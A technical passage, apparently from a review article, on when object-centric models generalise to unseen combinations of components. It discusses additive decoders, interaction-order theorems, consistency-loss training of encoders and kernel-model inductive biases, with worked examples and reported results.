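Suppose again that each component has one latent variable and that f̂(ẑ) = f(v(ẑ)) on the training images. Because f̂ is additive, its mixed derivative with respect to ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ is zero. Working out the same derivative for f(v(ẑ)) gives

0 = f₁′ · ∂²v₁/∂ẑ₁∂ẑ₂ + f₁″ · (∂v₁/∂ẑ₁)(∂v₁/∂ẑ₂) + f₂′ · ∂²v₂/∂ẑ₁∂ẑ₂ + f₂″ · (∂v₂/∂ẑ₁)(∂v₂/∂ẑ₂)

Here f₁′, f₁″, f₂′ and f₂″ are vectors with one entry per pixel. If they are linearly independent, the sum can be zero only if all four coefficients are zero. In particular, (∂v₁/∂ẑ₁)(∂v₁/∂ẑ₂) = 0, so the first height depends locally on only one code number. The same holds for the second height.

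Lachapelle and colleagues call this independence sufficient nonlinearity. In general, it covers all first and second derivatives of each component's image. Two objects with five latent variables each have 40 such derivatives in total, so the image needs at least 40 pixel values, which is easy to satisfy.

A linear generator fails because its second derivatives are zero. Suppose that the latent variables are the brightnesses of two lamps, and A₁ and A₂ are the pictures of each lamp at brightness 1. Then

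z₁A₁ + z₂A₂ = (z₁ + z₂) · (A₁ + A₂)/2 + (z₁ − z₂) · (A₁ − A₂)/2

The right-hand side is also an additive decoder, but its code mixes the lamps. If the two lamps light different pixels, the stricter assumption that each pixel depends on only one component excludes this decoder, because every lit pixel depends on both code numbers.

Sufficient nonlinearity also excludes some ordinary objects. If an object varies in brightness as well as position, its image is proportional to its brightness, so the second derivative with respect to brightness is zero. A set of vectors that contains zero cannot be linearly independent. The theorem therefore does not apply to such an object, although this does not prove that recovery would fail.

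The calculation above establishes only local disentanglement. Near each training combination, each learned component matches one true component, but which one it matches may differ between regions. Suppose training covers only pictures with both balls low or both high, as in the earlier example of two separate squares. Ball 1 could come first in the code for the low pictures, and ball 2 first in the code for the high ones. An additive decoder can fit this code if its first term draws ball 1 for low values and ball 2 for high values, and its second term does the opposite. Combining a low first number with a high second number then produces a picture with ball 1 in two places and ball 2 missing.

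For global disentanglement, Lachapelle and colleagues therefore assume that the training support is path-connected, meaning that a continuous path inside the support joins any two training combinations. The match between learned and true components then cannot change. Assume for simplicity that component 1 matches component 1. The difference f̂₁(ẑ₁) − f₁(v₁(ẑ)) has zero derivative, so it is a constant image c, and

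f₁(v₁(ẑ)) = f̂₁(ẑ₁) − c

The right-hand side depends only on ẑ₁. If we further assume that f₁ never maps two different values to the same image, v₁ also depends only on ẑ₁.

The result on new combinations follows from the form of the learned terms, f̂₁(ẑ₁) = f₁(v₁(ẑ₁)) + c and f̂₂(ẑ₂) = f₂(v₂(ẑ₂)) − c. These equations hold for every value seen in training, whether or not the two values occurred together. Adding them cancels c, so the decoder matches the generator on the entire recombination set. Lachapelle and colleagues stress that this result requires the restriction on the decoder as well as disentanglement.

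### Two balls that are never both high

Lachapelle and colleagues tested additive decoders on 64 × 64 colour images of two balls. One dataset was the earlier example, in which the balls move only up and down and no training image has both in the upper half. In two other datasets, the balls moved both vertically and horizontally, and their positions were independent in one dataset and dependent in the other. They compared the additive decoders with a decoder that could combine the latent variables in any way. Both types of decoder had very small reconstruction errors.

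For the heights, the latent matching score is 100 times the average absolute rank correlation between each true height and its matching code number. For balls that move in both directions, the score measures how well a regression tree predicts each ball's position from the matching part of the code. The table gives averages over ten random initialisations.

| Test images | Additive decoder | Non-additive decoder |
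|---|---|---|
| Heights only, combinations of the training kind | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Heights only, both balls high | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Both directions, independent positions | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Both directions, dependent positions | 99.9 | 78.1 |

A score of 70 is weak evidence that the components were recovered, because the completely mixed code (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) would also score 70 if the heights were independent and uniform. The non-additive decoder already had this problem on familiar images, so its score of 73.7 is not evidence of a new failure on unseen combinations. The additive decoder lost only two points on those combinations. With both balls high, the decoders' scores have standard errors of 5.0 and 4.6, and the gap of 15.8 points between them is a little more than twice its own standard error.

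The score measures the code the encoder assigns to an unseen image, whereas the theorem about new combinations concerns the decoder. But the decoders also differed, and only the additive one could draw both balls high. In a separate test with a disconnected training support, additive decoders scored lower, as the theory suggests they might.

### Orders of interaction

Additive generators cannot represent one object reflected in another. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady and colleagues replace additivity with increasingly complex orders of interaction, defined by which derivatives are zero everywhere. For latent variables z_i and z_j from different components, the orders are as follows.

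| Interaction of order at most | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∂f_n/∂z_i · ∂f_n/∂z_j = 0 for every pixel n | no pixel responds to both |
| 1 | ∂²f/∂z_i∂z_j = 0 | z_i does not change the effect of z_j |
| 2 | ∂³f/∂z_i∂z_j∂z_k = 0 for every latent variable z_k | z_i may change the effect of z_j, but only at a constant rate |
| n (n ≥ 1) | every derivative of order n + 1 that involves both z_i and z_j is zero | the joint effect is a polynomial of degree at most n |

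Order 0 is the assumption of one component per pixel, and order 1 is additivity.

The principle in the paper's title is that parts of the same component interact in a more complex way than parts of different components. For example, one can move a car without changing the street, but moving only its front half would destroy the car. The formal version requires some n such that interactions between components have order at most n, while no component can be split into two parts whose interaction has order at most n. For n = 0, the condition on splitting components is equivalent to irreducibility.

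*Interaction Asymmetry* proves two theorems for n = 0, 1 and 2. Theorem 4.3 concerns the training support. It assumes that

- f is smooth and invertible, and has interaction asymmetry even after any linear change of variables within a component;
- the derivatives of f for different components meet an independence condition similar to sufficient nonlinearity;
- the training support is regular closed (defined below), path-connected and aligned-connected.

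Any smooth, invertible decoder then disentangles the true components on the training support if it reproduces the training images and the interactions between its learned components have order at most n there. If the decoder split a true component between two learned ones, those two would have to reproduce the complex interaction between that component's parts, which the limit on order rules out.

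A regular closed support has no parts of lower dimension than the latent space. This excludes a curve or a cross made of two lines, but allows a cross with thick arms. Aligned-connectedness means that, for any fixed value of one component, the training combinations with that value form a single connected piece. Without this condition, a function can be additive near every training combination but not additive as a whole. Brady and colleagues give the example of a C-shaped support, with a block where z₁ is between −1 and 0 and two arms, one above the other, where z₁ is between 0 and 1. Let f be z₁³ in the upper arm and 0 elsewhere. The mixed derivative is zero throughout the support. If f were additive, moving from the height of the lower arm to that of the upper arm would change f by the same amount at every z₁, but it changes f by 0 at z₁ = −0.5 and by 0.125 at z₁ = 0.5.

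Theorem 4.4 concerns new combinations. It assumes that f and f̂ are smooth and invertible, that their interactions between components have order at most n everywhere, and that the training support is regular closed. If f̂ disentangles the components on the training support, it also does so on the recombination set. The theorem relies on a general form that holds for every n ≥ 1:

f(z) = Σ_k f_k(z_k) + Σ_α c_α z^α

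Each z^α is a product of at most n latent variables, counting repeats, from at least two components, and c_α is a constant vector with one entry per pixel. The functions f_k can be arbitrarily complicated, but the interaction has to be a polynomial, so a finite list of coefficients describes it completely. Two objects with five latent variables each have 25 such products when n = 2. Brady and colleagues expect the theorems to hold for larger n but have not proved this.

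### One unknown coefficient

For two components with one latent variable each, a generator with interactions of order at most 2 has the form

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + c · z₁z₂

If training covers only the two axes, where z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0, the product is always zero and the data say nothing about c. The table of lit areas had the same problem. But any small region with an interior determines c, because the four corners of a rectangle with sides δ and ε satisfy

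f(a + δ, b + ε) − f(a + δ, b) − f(a, b + ε) + f(a, b) = c · δε

The terms f₁ and f₂ cancel. To put numbers to this, let z₁ and z₂ be the degrees to which the triangle and the circle are enlarged, between 0 and 1, and let the area be 2z₁ + 3z₂ + c · z₁z₂. Suppose that training covers the axes and the small square in which both values are at most 0.1. If the area at (0.1, 0.1) is 0.49, then

c = (0.49 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0) / 0.01 = −1

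and the area at (1, 1) is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The calculation is exact only if the measurements are. An error of up to 0.001 in each of the four areas could change c by up to 0.4. With a square of side 0.5, the same errors could change it by at most 0.016. A tiny region therefore identifies c in principle but estimates it poorly.

A non-zero c also reduces the ambiguity in the code. If the generator is additive, each latent variable can undergo any smooth, invertible re-description. Here, let h₁ and h₂ be the re-descriptions and ĉ the decoder's coefficient. Comparing mixed derivatives gives

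ĉ · h₁′(z₁) · h₂′(z₂) = c

This can hold for all z₁ and z₂ only if both derivatives are constant, so the code can differ from the true values only by a shift and a change of scale.

### A missing condition in the second theorem

Theorem 4.4 is false as stated because it lacks a condition such as connected support. The published conference version has the same wording. The earlier example of two separate squares gives a counterexample once the generator is made invertible. Let f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, 0), and let f̂ be the same function with the undetermined offset applied to the third output. Both functions are additive everywhere and invertible onto their images. They agree on both training squares, so f̂ disentangles the components there. But with an offset of 1, the third output of f̂ is 1 or −1 instead of 0 when one value is low and the other high. Re-describing the code cannot correct this,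 because the first two outputs already fix z₁ and z₂.

Theorem 4.4 does not list path-connectedness as an assumption, but its proof in the appendix uses it at one step. At another step, the proof concludes that a function with zero derivative is constant, which may not be true if a component's values fall into separate ranges. The omission matters mainly when Theorem 4.4 is applied alone to a disentangled code obtained in some other way, because Theorem 4.3 already assumes a path-connected support.

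### Occlusion, hidden objects and the number of components

Occlusion is the most serious difficulty for images. Small shapes often do not overlap. A learner that measured c in the small square would then find c = 0 and predict an area of 5 for the enlarged shapes, even if these overlap and the true area is 4. Raising n does not help, because a polynomial that is zero on an open region is zero everywhere. No finite order describes objects that interact in one region of the latent space but not in another. This also applies to reflections that appear only when two objects come close.

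Lachapelle and colleagues removed images with occlusion from the datasets in which the balls moved in both directions. But each ball could still appear in almost any position, so the recombination set contains pairs that overlap. For such a pair, an additive decoder adds the two balls' colours, whereas a camera would show one ball in front of the other. This is consistent with the theorem about new combinations, which guarantees realistic images only if every combination in the recombination set is realistic.

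The theorems also fit the attributes of a single object poorly. Suppose brightness b and position p are separate components, and the image is b · s(p), where s(p) is the picture of the object at unit brightness. Differentiating once with respect to b and n times with respect to p gives the n-th derivative of s. This is zero everywhere only if every pixel's value is a polynomial in p. The value of a pixel that lights up as the object passes and then goes dark again is not a polynomial in p. The theorems therefore do not cover held-out combinations of an object's attributes, such as the squares on the right of the image that earlier experiments held out.

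*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) relaxes the ban on shared pixels. In one theorem, two latent variables from different components may affect some of the same pixels, as long as neither variable's set of pixels contains the other's. This allows partial occlusion and some shadows, but not a lamp whose brightness affects every pixel of a smaller object. Among other conditions, the learned decoder must have no more non-zero derivatives than the true generator. The theorem guarantees that the components are recovered locally, but does not cover combinations outside the assumed set of scenes.

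The theorems from Lachapelle and colleagues and both groups of Brady and colleagues also need an invertible generator. Two identical objects violate this requirement, as do the completely hidden objects already mentioned. If two identical discs trade places by moving around each other, the final image is the same as the first, but the latent vector has changed. An encoder that tracks each disc continuously would have to give the same image two different codes. Matthes and colleagues avoid this problem by defining disentanglement for the decoder alone. To get from local to global disentanglement, they require that any closed loop in the latent space can shrink to a point. Two discs that cannot overlap violate this condition, because a loop in which one disc circles the other cannot shrink to a point. Matthes and colleagues note, however, that the condition can be weakened.

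Finally, the learner has to know how many components there are and how many latent variables each one has. *Mechanistic Independence* shows that, under the strict assumption of separate pixels, a learner with too few components can still have each one correspond to a group of true components. Dividing the latent variables more finely gives a stronger guarantee but a smaller class of generators, and Lachapelle and colleagues leave open whether a learner could find the right division itself. In practice, models often have far more latent variables than the data require. The sprite models in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* had four components with 16 latent variables each, although each object had only five. The components' codes contained information about other objects, which the decoders apparently ignored.

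### Penalties instead of exact restrictions

To apply their theory to larger images, Brady and colleagues trained a transformer that generates each pixel by attending to the learned components. The attention weight A_{n,k} determines how much component k contributes to pixel n. If the weight is zero, the pixel does not depend on that component. They added two penalties to the reconstruction error. The interaction penalty is the sum of A_{n,j} · A_{n,k} over all pixels and pairs of components, and it takes much less computation than the compositional contrast. The capacity penalty, taken from variational autoencoders, discourages the model from using unnecessary latent variables.

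They tested the model on sprites and on CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six objects that cast shadows and reflections. The segmentation score in the table compares the true outlines of the objects with a map that assigns each pixel to the component that influences it most. The separation score is that component's average share of the total influence on a pixel. Both scores are percentages, averaged over three seeds.

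| Model | Penalties | Sprites, segmentation | Sprites, separation | CLEVR6, segmentation | CLEVR6, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer | interaction | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer | capacity | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer | both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Slot Attention with separate decoding | none | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

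Most of the improvement came from the capacity penalty. Adding the interaction penalty raised the separation score by another two to four points, but using the interaction penalty alone made the results on CLEVR6 worse. This does not contradict the theory, which requires both restrictions, but the evidence for the part about interactions is fairly weak. The last model decodes each component separately and combines the results only at the end. It has the highest separation score on CLEVR6, partly because it cannot draw reflections between objects.

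The interaction penalty pushes the model towards at most one component per pixel, so the experiments do not specifically test generators with interactions of order 2. They also measure only disentanglement and hold out no combinations. Theorem 4.4 requires limited interactions for every code, but the penalty acts only on the codes of training images. Building the general form into the decoder would solve this, but Brady and colleagues found such decoders hard to train for higher orders, even on toy data. The encoder would also have to meet the separate condition that Wiedemer and colleagues impose.

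## Generalising encoders and generalising decoders

The theorems about additive decoders and orders of interaction determine what image a decoder produces from a new combination of codes. In perception, the encoder must do the reverse and map a new image to its code. Ordinary training makes the encoder invert the decoder only on the training images. The decoder can therefore produce the correct image for every combination while the encoder assigns the wrong codes to images of new combinations.

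In the earlier example of two balls that are never both raised in training, the encoder (z₁ + z₁z₂, z₂) is correct on every training image but returns (2, 1) when both balls are at height 1. An additive decoder that fits the training images renders this image correctly from the code (1, 1), but from the encoder's code (2, 1) it renders the first ball at height 2. Restricting the decoder further would not help, because the error is in the encoder.

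### Training on recombined codes

In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer and colleagues use the decoder to produce the images that the encoder lacks. They encode two training images and build a new code z′ by taking each component's code from one image or the other at random. The decoder turns z′ into a picture, and the encoder reads the picture back. The consistency loss is the average of

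‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

In the example, the training codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) can recombine into (1, 1). The decoder draws both balls at height 1, the encoder returns (2, 1), and the loss is 1. Minimising the loss corrects the encoder without new images or labels. Since the encoder may return the components in a different order, the method first finds the best match between the two sets of components.

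The main theorem gives conditions under which an encoder and decoder with zero reconstruction loss and zero consistency loss are together correct on the whole recombination set. The generator must be smooth and invertible, each pixel must respond to at most one component, and the components must be irreducible, as in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. The training support must be convex and have component coverage. The decoder must be additive, and on the training codes each of its pixels must respond to at most one component.

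The proof has three steps:

1. On the training support, each learned component matches one true component. Convexity is useful here because the straight line between two training combinations with the same z₁ stays inside the support. The code for z₁ does not change along that line, so it depends on z₁ alone.
2. A generator with one component per pixel is additive, and so is the decoder. They agree on the training support, so they also agree on new combinations: f̂(h(z)) = f(z), where h(z) is the correct code for z.
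3. Zero consistency loss means that ĝ(f̂(h(z))) = h(z) for every combination. Replacing f̂(h(z)) with f(z) gives ĝ(f(z)) = h(z), so the encoder reads every new image correctly.

The third step depends on the second. If the decoder renders a new combination incorrectly, the consistency loss trains the encoder to invert an incorrect image.

This can happen under the theorem's stated assumptions, which allow the training support to be as thin as a line. Suppose that z₁ = z₂ in every training image, and let

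f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, 2z₂)

f̂(ẑ₁, ẑ₂) = (ẑ₁, ẑ₂, 2ẑ₁)

Both functions are additive, and in both, each pixel depends on a single component. They produce the same training images, but in the decoder the third pixel depends on the wrong component. With an encoder that returns the first two pixels, both losses are zero, but the model reconstructs the new image f(0, 1) = (0, 1, 2) as (0, 1, 0). The proof differentiates with respect to one component while the other stays fixed, so each component must be able to vary on its own. A convex support with a nonempty interior allows this.

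### Results for Slot Attention

The training support in the experiments has thickness. Wiedemer and colleagues trained on images of two sprites that differed by at most about 18 per cent of the range in each latent variable, with one sprite shifted sideways to keep them apart. Before overlapping sprites are removed, this band covers only about 1 per cent of the combinations of position, size and colour. The new combinations came from outside the band.

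To find out which half of the model failed, they measured the decoder's error separately. For each new image, they found two test images from inside the band, each containing a different one of its sprites in the same state. They encoded both images, combined the codes for the matching sprites and decoded the result. An additive decoder drew the new combinations well, but the complete autoencoder reconstructed them badly until training included the consistency loss.

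They then changed Slot Attention one step at a time. Its usual decoder draws each object with a mask and makes the masks add up to 1 at every pixel, so one object's mask affects the others. Computing each mask separately makes the decoder additive. Slot Attention also starts from random values each time it encodes an image, which makes it hard to get exactly the same code twice, so the last version used fixed starting values. The table gives R² on new combinations. On familiar ones, every version scored 0.99 on both measures.

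| Version | Identifiability | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss and fixed start | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Identifiability measures how well the code for each object predicts that object's true latent variables. The additive decoder alone barely changed identifiability or reconstruction, as one would expect if the encoder was the obstacle. The consistency loss accounts for most of the gain in identifiability, and the fixed start for most of the gain in reconstruction. No version combined the consistency loss with the usual decoder, so the table does not show whether the loss needs an additive decoder to work.

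The scores cover only the 5 to 10 runs per model that separated the objects in familiar images, which Wiedemer and colleagues selected by inspecting the results. This is a fair way to isolate the problem of new combinations, but it reveals little about how often the whole procedure works. The theorem does not strictly cover the sprites, because they move around a shared canvas and some recombined codes must make them overlap. Wiedemer and colleagues also point out that in more complex scenes, random recombination could produce an image with two backgrounds. *TimeSAE* (2026) has since applied the same loss to explanations of time-series models.

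### The constraint on an encoder

*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, ICML 2026) examines whether restricting the encoder's form can remove the need for a decoder. The paper calls a method generative if it obtains codes by inverting a decoder, and non-generative if it learns the encoder directly.

The restriction on a decoder is a fixed pattern of zeros in its derivatives. For example, an additive function has zero mixed derivatives. One can build such a pattern into the architecture or penalise departures from it, including at codes absent from the training data.

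The inverse of an additive function need not be additive. Take a generator with two latent variables and two pixels:

x₁ = z₁ + z₁² − z₂

x₂ = z₂ − z₁²

Adding the two equations gives z₁ = x₁ + x₂, so z₂ = x₂ + (x₁ + x₂)². The second formula contains the product 2x₁x₂, and its mixed derivative with respect to the two pixels is therefore 2. A penalty on mixed derivatives in the encoder would exclude the correct encoder.

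The encoder does obey a constraint, but in different directions. Let g be the true inverse, so that g_s(f(z)) = z_s for each latent variable s. Differentiating this equation with respect to z₁ and then z₂ gives

v₁ᵀ H_s v₂ + Σ_n (∂g_s/∂x_n) · (∂²f_n/∂z₁∂z₂) = 0

Here v₁ and v₂ are the directions in which the image moves when z₁ and z₂ change, respectively, and H_s contains the second derivatives of g_s. The sum is zero if f is additive, which leaves v₁ᵀ H_s v₂ = 0. In the example, v₁ is (1 + 2z₁, −2z₁), v₂ is (−1, 1), and every entry of H₂ is 2, so the product is zero. Because v₁ changes with z₁, the encoder's constraint applies along different directions for different images, unlike the decoder's, which always applies along the same axes.

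When there are as many pixel values as latent variables, this is manageable because the encoder's first derivatives determine v₁ and v₂. Real images have far more pixel values than latent variables, so the possible images form a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all pixel patterns. At each image, v₁ and v₂ span the tangent space, the flat plane that touches the surface there. The encoder also assigns codes to pixel patterns off the surface, so its first derivatives no longer determine the tangent space.

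Theorem 3.2 shows this for the case where the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of latent variables. Given any image, any symmetric matrix of second derivatives for each latent variable, and almost any first derivatives, some generator in the permitted class produces that image and has an inverse with exactly those derivatives there. Without information about the tangent space, almost no encoder can therefore be ruled out from its first and second derivatives at an image.

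The condition on dimensions is easy to meet. For two objects with five latent variables per object, it requires 1,000 pixel values, and a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288. By counting equations, Brady and colleagues expect that d(d + 1)/2 pixel values, or 55 in this case, would generally be enough for d latent variables.

Restricting the encoder's architecture is difficult for a related reason. Suppose that a class of encoders contains the inverses of all additive functions and the sum of any two of its members. With equal numbers of pixels and latent variables, such a class can approximate every continuous function. For example, (x₁ − x₂², x₂) and (−x₁ − x₂², −x₂) are both inverses of additive functions, and their sum is (−2x₂², 0). Similar sums produce all polynomials. The result suggests that practical encoders face the same difficulty but does not prove it, because adding two neural networks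 of a fixed size can produce a function that no network of that size can represent.

Brady and colleagues conclude that restricting an encoder as needed is generally infeasible, because nobody has observed the data manifold at new combinations. For an additive generator, however, the training data still determine the tangent space at a new combination. Since v₁ depends only on z₁ and v₂ only on z₂, that space consists of directions that already occurred in training. Using these directions requires knowing how each component changes the image, which is most of what a decoder learns. Brady and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest against restricting an encoder without learning anything about the generator.

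It also assumes that the generator is smooth and invertible, with only polynomial interactions between components, as in *Interaction Asymmetry*. Brady and colleagues describe such generators as the largest class for which anyone has shown that familiar combinations determine the new ones. This claim relies on Theorem 4.4, so it also needs the condition on connected support that the theorem omits. They acknowledge that severe occlusion and complex shadows may fall outside the class, and that encoders might be easier to restrict for other generators.

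### Animals on new backgrounds

Brady and colleagues tested encoders on PUG, a set of photorealistic synthetic images of animals that vary in species, position, texture and background. The encoders processed patches of each image with a vision transformer, then divided the result into three component codes. Some encoders learned to predict labels, while others learned with a decoder to reconstruct images. For the models that reconstructed images, a simple classifier trained on familiar images predicted the animals and backgrounds from the codes.

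All the encoders scored close to 100 per cent on familiar combinations. The last column shows accuracy on new combinations for encoders trained from scratch.

| New combination | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 11,520 | 32,000 | at most 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 27,520 | 16,000 | 53–65% |
| Two animals | 21,760 | 21,760 | 96–99.9% |

In the last test, the two animals never hide each other. Brady and colleagues relate the high scores to the special case in which each pixel depends on only one component. A correct encoder can then read each component from its own pixels and ignore the rest. The encoder evidently learned which pixels those are, although nothing in the training forced it to.

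The tests also used different amounts of training data, which makes the first and last rows harder to compare. But this cannot explain the whole pattern, because the texture test had the most training images and its encoders still did much worse than those in the test with two animals.

### Search and replay

If a decoder draws new combinations correctly, there are two ways to use it for reading them. Gradient search works on one image at a time. It starts from the encoder's code and adjusts the code step by step to reduce the difference between the decoder's picture and the image:

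‖x − f̂(ẑ)‖²

For the two balls, a successful search would start at (2, 1) and end at (1, 1). Generative replay instead improves the encoder in advance by minimising the consistency loss on recombined codes with the decoder fixed.

On new pairs of animal and background, replay raised accuracy considerably for every type of vision transformer, and search raised it further. In one comparison, replay reached 83.4 per cent, while encoders trained without a decoder scored below 1 per cent. Search also helped with new textures, where replay could not be used because each component code described a whole animal, so swapping codes could not separate its texture from its shape.

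Some of the improvement from search may come from a term that Brady and colleagues added, rather than from inverting the decoder. The term favours codes for which the classifier gives a confident answer, to keep the search among codes like those in training. Search is slow, taking nearly three minutes for a batch of 32 images (750 steps at about 215 milliseconds each). Replay took roughly 42 minutes (15,000 steps at about 170 milliseconds each), but it is needed only once. Afterwards the encoder processes a new image in a single pass, without the decoder.

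The results support using a decoder more clearly than they support the theory about how to restrict it. A polynomial interaction cannot exactly represent an animal hiding part of its background, and the interaction penalty from *Interaction Asymmetry* enforced the theoretical restriction only approximately. When Brady and colleagues removed this penalty and used a more flexible transformer, accuracy after replay fell only from 83.4 to 78.5 per cent, so most of the benefit did not depend on the explicit restriction. Separate codes for the components may matter more, since a convolutional decoder without them gained much less from search than the structured transformer did.

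Search can also fail because the decoder is wrong. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which describe a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few concepts chosen from a large set. Their decoder is linear, with one vector for each concept. In one example of their test, training includes concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The encoders did poorly on new combinations. Replacing them with search did not fix this when the search used the same learned vectors, because many of those vectors pointed in the wrong directions. With the true vectors, search recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

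### Encoders that generalise without a decoder

Theorem 3.2 concerns the constraints one can impose on an encoder. It does not rule out an encoder learning the right function without a suitable constraint, though Brady and colleagues state that success then depends on where optimisation happens to end. The paper's earlier title, *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*, made a stronger claim than the current title, which is a question.

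Pretraining affects which solution optimisation reaches. Vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, which is small by current standards, still did poorly on new pairs of animal and background. Those pretrained on much larger collections, such as DINOv2 and especially SigLIP2, did far better. Additional labelled data also helped. The large collections may have contained some of the held-out combinations, such as a penguin in a desert, and the pretrained models differed in architecture and training objective as well as in data. The comparison therefore shows that encoders can improve a great deal without a decoder, but it does not show which difference was responsible. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, the diversity of the data mattered more than its quantity, and pretrained encoders did better than chance on new combinations but still made errors.

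Smaller models can also succeed without replay. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* tested Slot Attention, without a consistency loss, on unseen combinations of a single object's properties. For new pairs of shape and colour, Slot Attention's reconstruction error was 9.8, compared with 180 for an ordinary autoencoder, and errors below 20 are barely visible in those images. It did worse on a heart at new angles, probably because local details of the heart, such as the dip at the top, never appeared at those angles in training.

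The same work then used shapes made of five squares, whose edges and corners look alike across shapes. A simplified model with a single component code reconstructed familiar shapes well at unseen rotations. However, the accuracy of a classifier that identified the shape from the code fell from 97.7 per cent on familiar combinations of shape and rotation to 49.9 per cent on new ones. The code contained enough information for the decoder to redraw the image, but in a form that the classifier could not use reliably. Each experiment used one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

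## What trained networks learn when several answers fit

When the data and the function class allow several answers, a trained network's inductive bias determines which one it gives. Researchers can work out this answer in advance for kernel models, but not for most networks.

### The small table as a kernel model

A kernel model turns each input into a fixed list of features and learns one weight per feature. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, it ends with the weights that have the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the data. Very wide neural networks can behave approximately like kernel models, so *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) uses them to study how networks recombine familiar parts.

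In the table of lit areas, f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 3, f(1,0) = 2, and f(1,1) is unseen. Suppose each cell has one feature for its value of a and one for its value of b, both equal to 1, and a feature equal to √β for its combination of the two values. There is no constant term. The similarity K of two cells is the sum of the products of their corresponding features. It is 2 + β for a cell with itself, 1 for two cells that share one value, and 0 for two cells that share none.

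The prediction of a kernel model is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

With d = 2 + β, fitting the three seen cells requires

d·α₀₀ + α₀₁ + α₁₀ = 0

α₀₀ + d·α₀₁ = 3

α₀₀ + d·α₁₀ = 2

The missing cell shares one value with (0,1), one with (1,0) and none with (0,0), so its prediction is α₀₁ + α₁₀. Solving the equations gives

f(1,1) = 5d / (d² − 2)

If β = 0, then d = 2 and the prediction is 5, the additive answer. If β = 1, the prediction is 15/7, or about 2.14. As β grows, the prediction approaches 0. For β = 1, each prediction breaks down as follows.

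| Cell | From a | From b | From the whole combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.52 | 0.19 | −0.71 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.52 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 3 |
| (1,0) | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 2 |
| (1,1) | 0.90 | 1.24 | none | 2.14 |

The feature for each whole combination accounts for part of its training value but doesn't help predict a new cell. An unpenalised constant term would raise the last prediction to 3, which is still too low if the true function is additive.

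For every β above 0, the model can represent any function on the table, so changing β changes only which function training favours. The model w₀ + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab from the first section can also represent any function on the table, yet gradient descent from zero weights gave 5. The two models differ in their features and their answers, although the data, function class and algorithm are the same.

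A kernel model also gives a definite answer where the data contain no evidence. In the earlier 3 × 3 table with two unlinked groups of cells, any offset t between the groups fitted the data. With β = 0, the minimum-norm solution always has t = −1, because that value makes the weights smallest.

### Sums over familiar combinations

Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Any two different values of a component are then equally similar, so a model can generalise only through shared components. The features in the small table have this property. A very wide network with random weights preserves it, so the theory also covers models that learn only the last layer of such a network.

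For an input z, let Conj(z) contain every set J of components whose values in z occurred together in at least one training example. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the model's output always has the form

f(z) = Σ f_J(z_J), summing over all J in Conj(z)

where z_J contains the values of the components in J. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. The model assigns a value to each part and to each combination of parts that it has seen, and adds up those that apply.

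The proof splits each similarity into one contribution for every set of components that the two inputs share. In the small table, a shared value contributes 1 and a shared pair contributes a further β. Collecting the contributions for one set J from all training examples gives f_J. If no training example contains the combination z_J, this term is zero.

With two components, the model can fit any training table, but its output for an unseen pair is always f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). This rules out some simple tasks. Suppose that A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and that the model has to say whether two items belong together. From A = B and B = C, one can infer A = C. Let the correct output be positive for equivalent items and negative for others, and suppose that the pairs (A,C), (D,F), (A,F) and (D,C) are all unseen. An additive function satisfies

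f(A,C) + f(D,F) = f(A,F) + f(D,C)

The left-hand side should be positive and the right-hand side negative, so the model must get at least one pair wrong. The training data may well determine all four answers for a learner that assumes an equivalence relation. The kernel model does not make that assumption, and its inductive bias leads to a different solution.

The model can order items, by contrast, because whether A ranks above B depends on the difference between their ranks, which is a sum of one term per item. With three or more components, the model can also use partial combinations. In one task, the first component is a context that determines which of two features decides the answer. If every pairing of context and feature occurs in training, the model can store the right answer for each pairing where the feature is relevant and zero for the others. It can then answer correctly for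 a new pair of features.

### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

Training may not find a correct sum even when one exists. In the small table with β = 1, the model would predict 2.14 instead of 5 even if the true function were additive. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak, because some of what the model learns about the parts ends up in its memory of whole combinations.

They calculate the size of the leak for a family of addition tasks. Each component stands for a number, and the correct output is the sum of the two. Training contains every pair in which at least one number comes from a chosen set of p numbers. If the chosen numbers average zero, and so do all the numbers, the prediction for a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by a constant m. In terms of β, their formula becomes

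m = p / (p + β)

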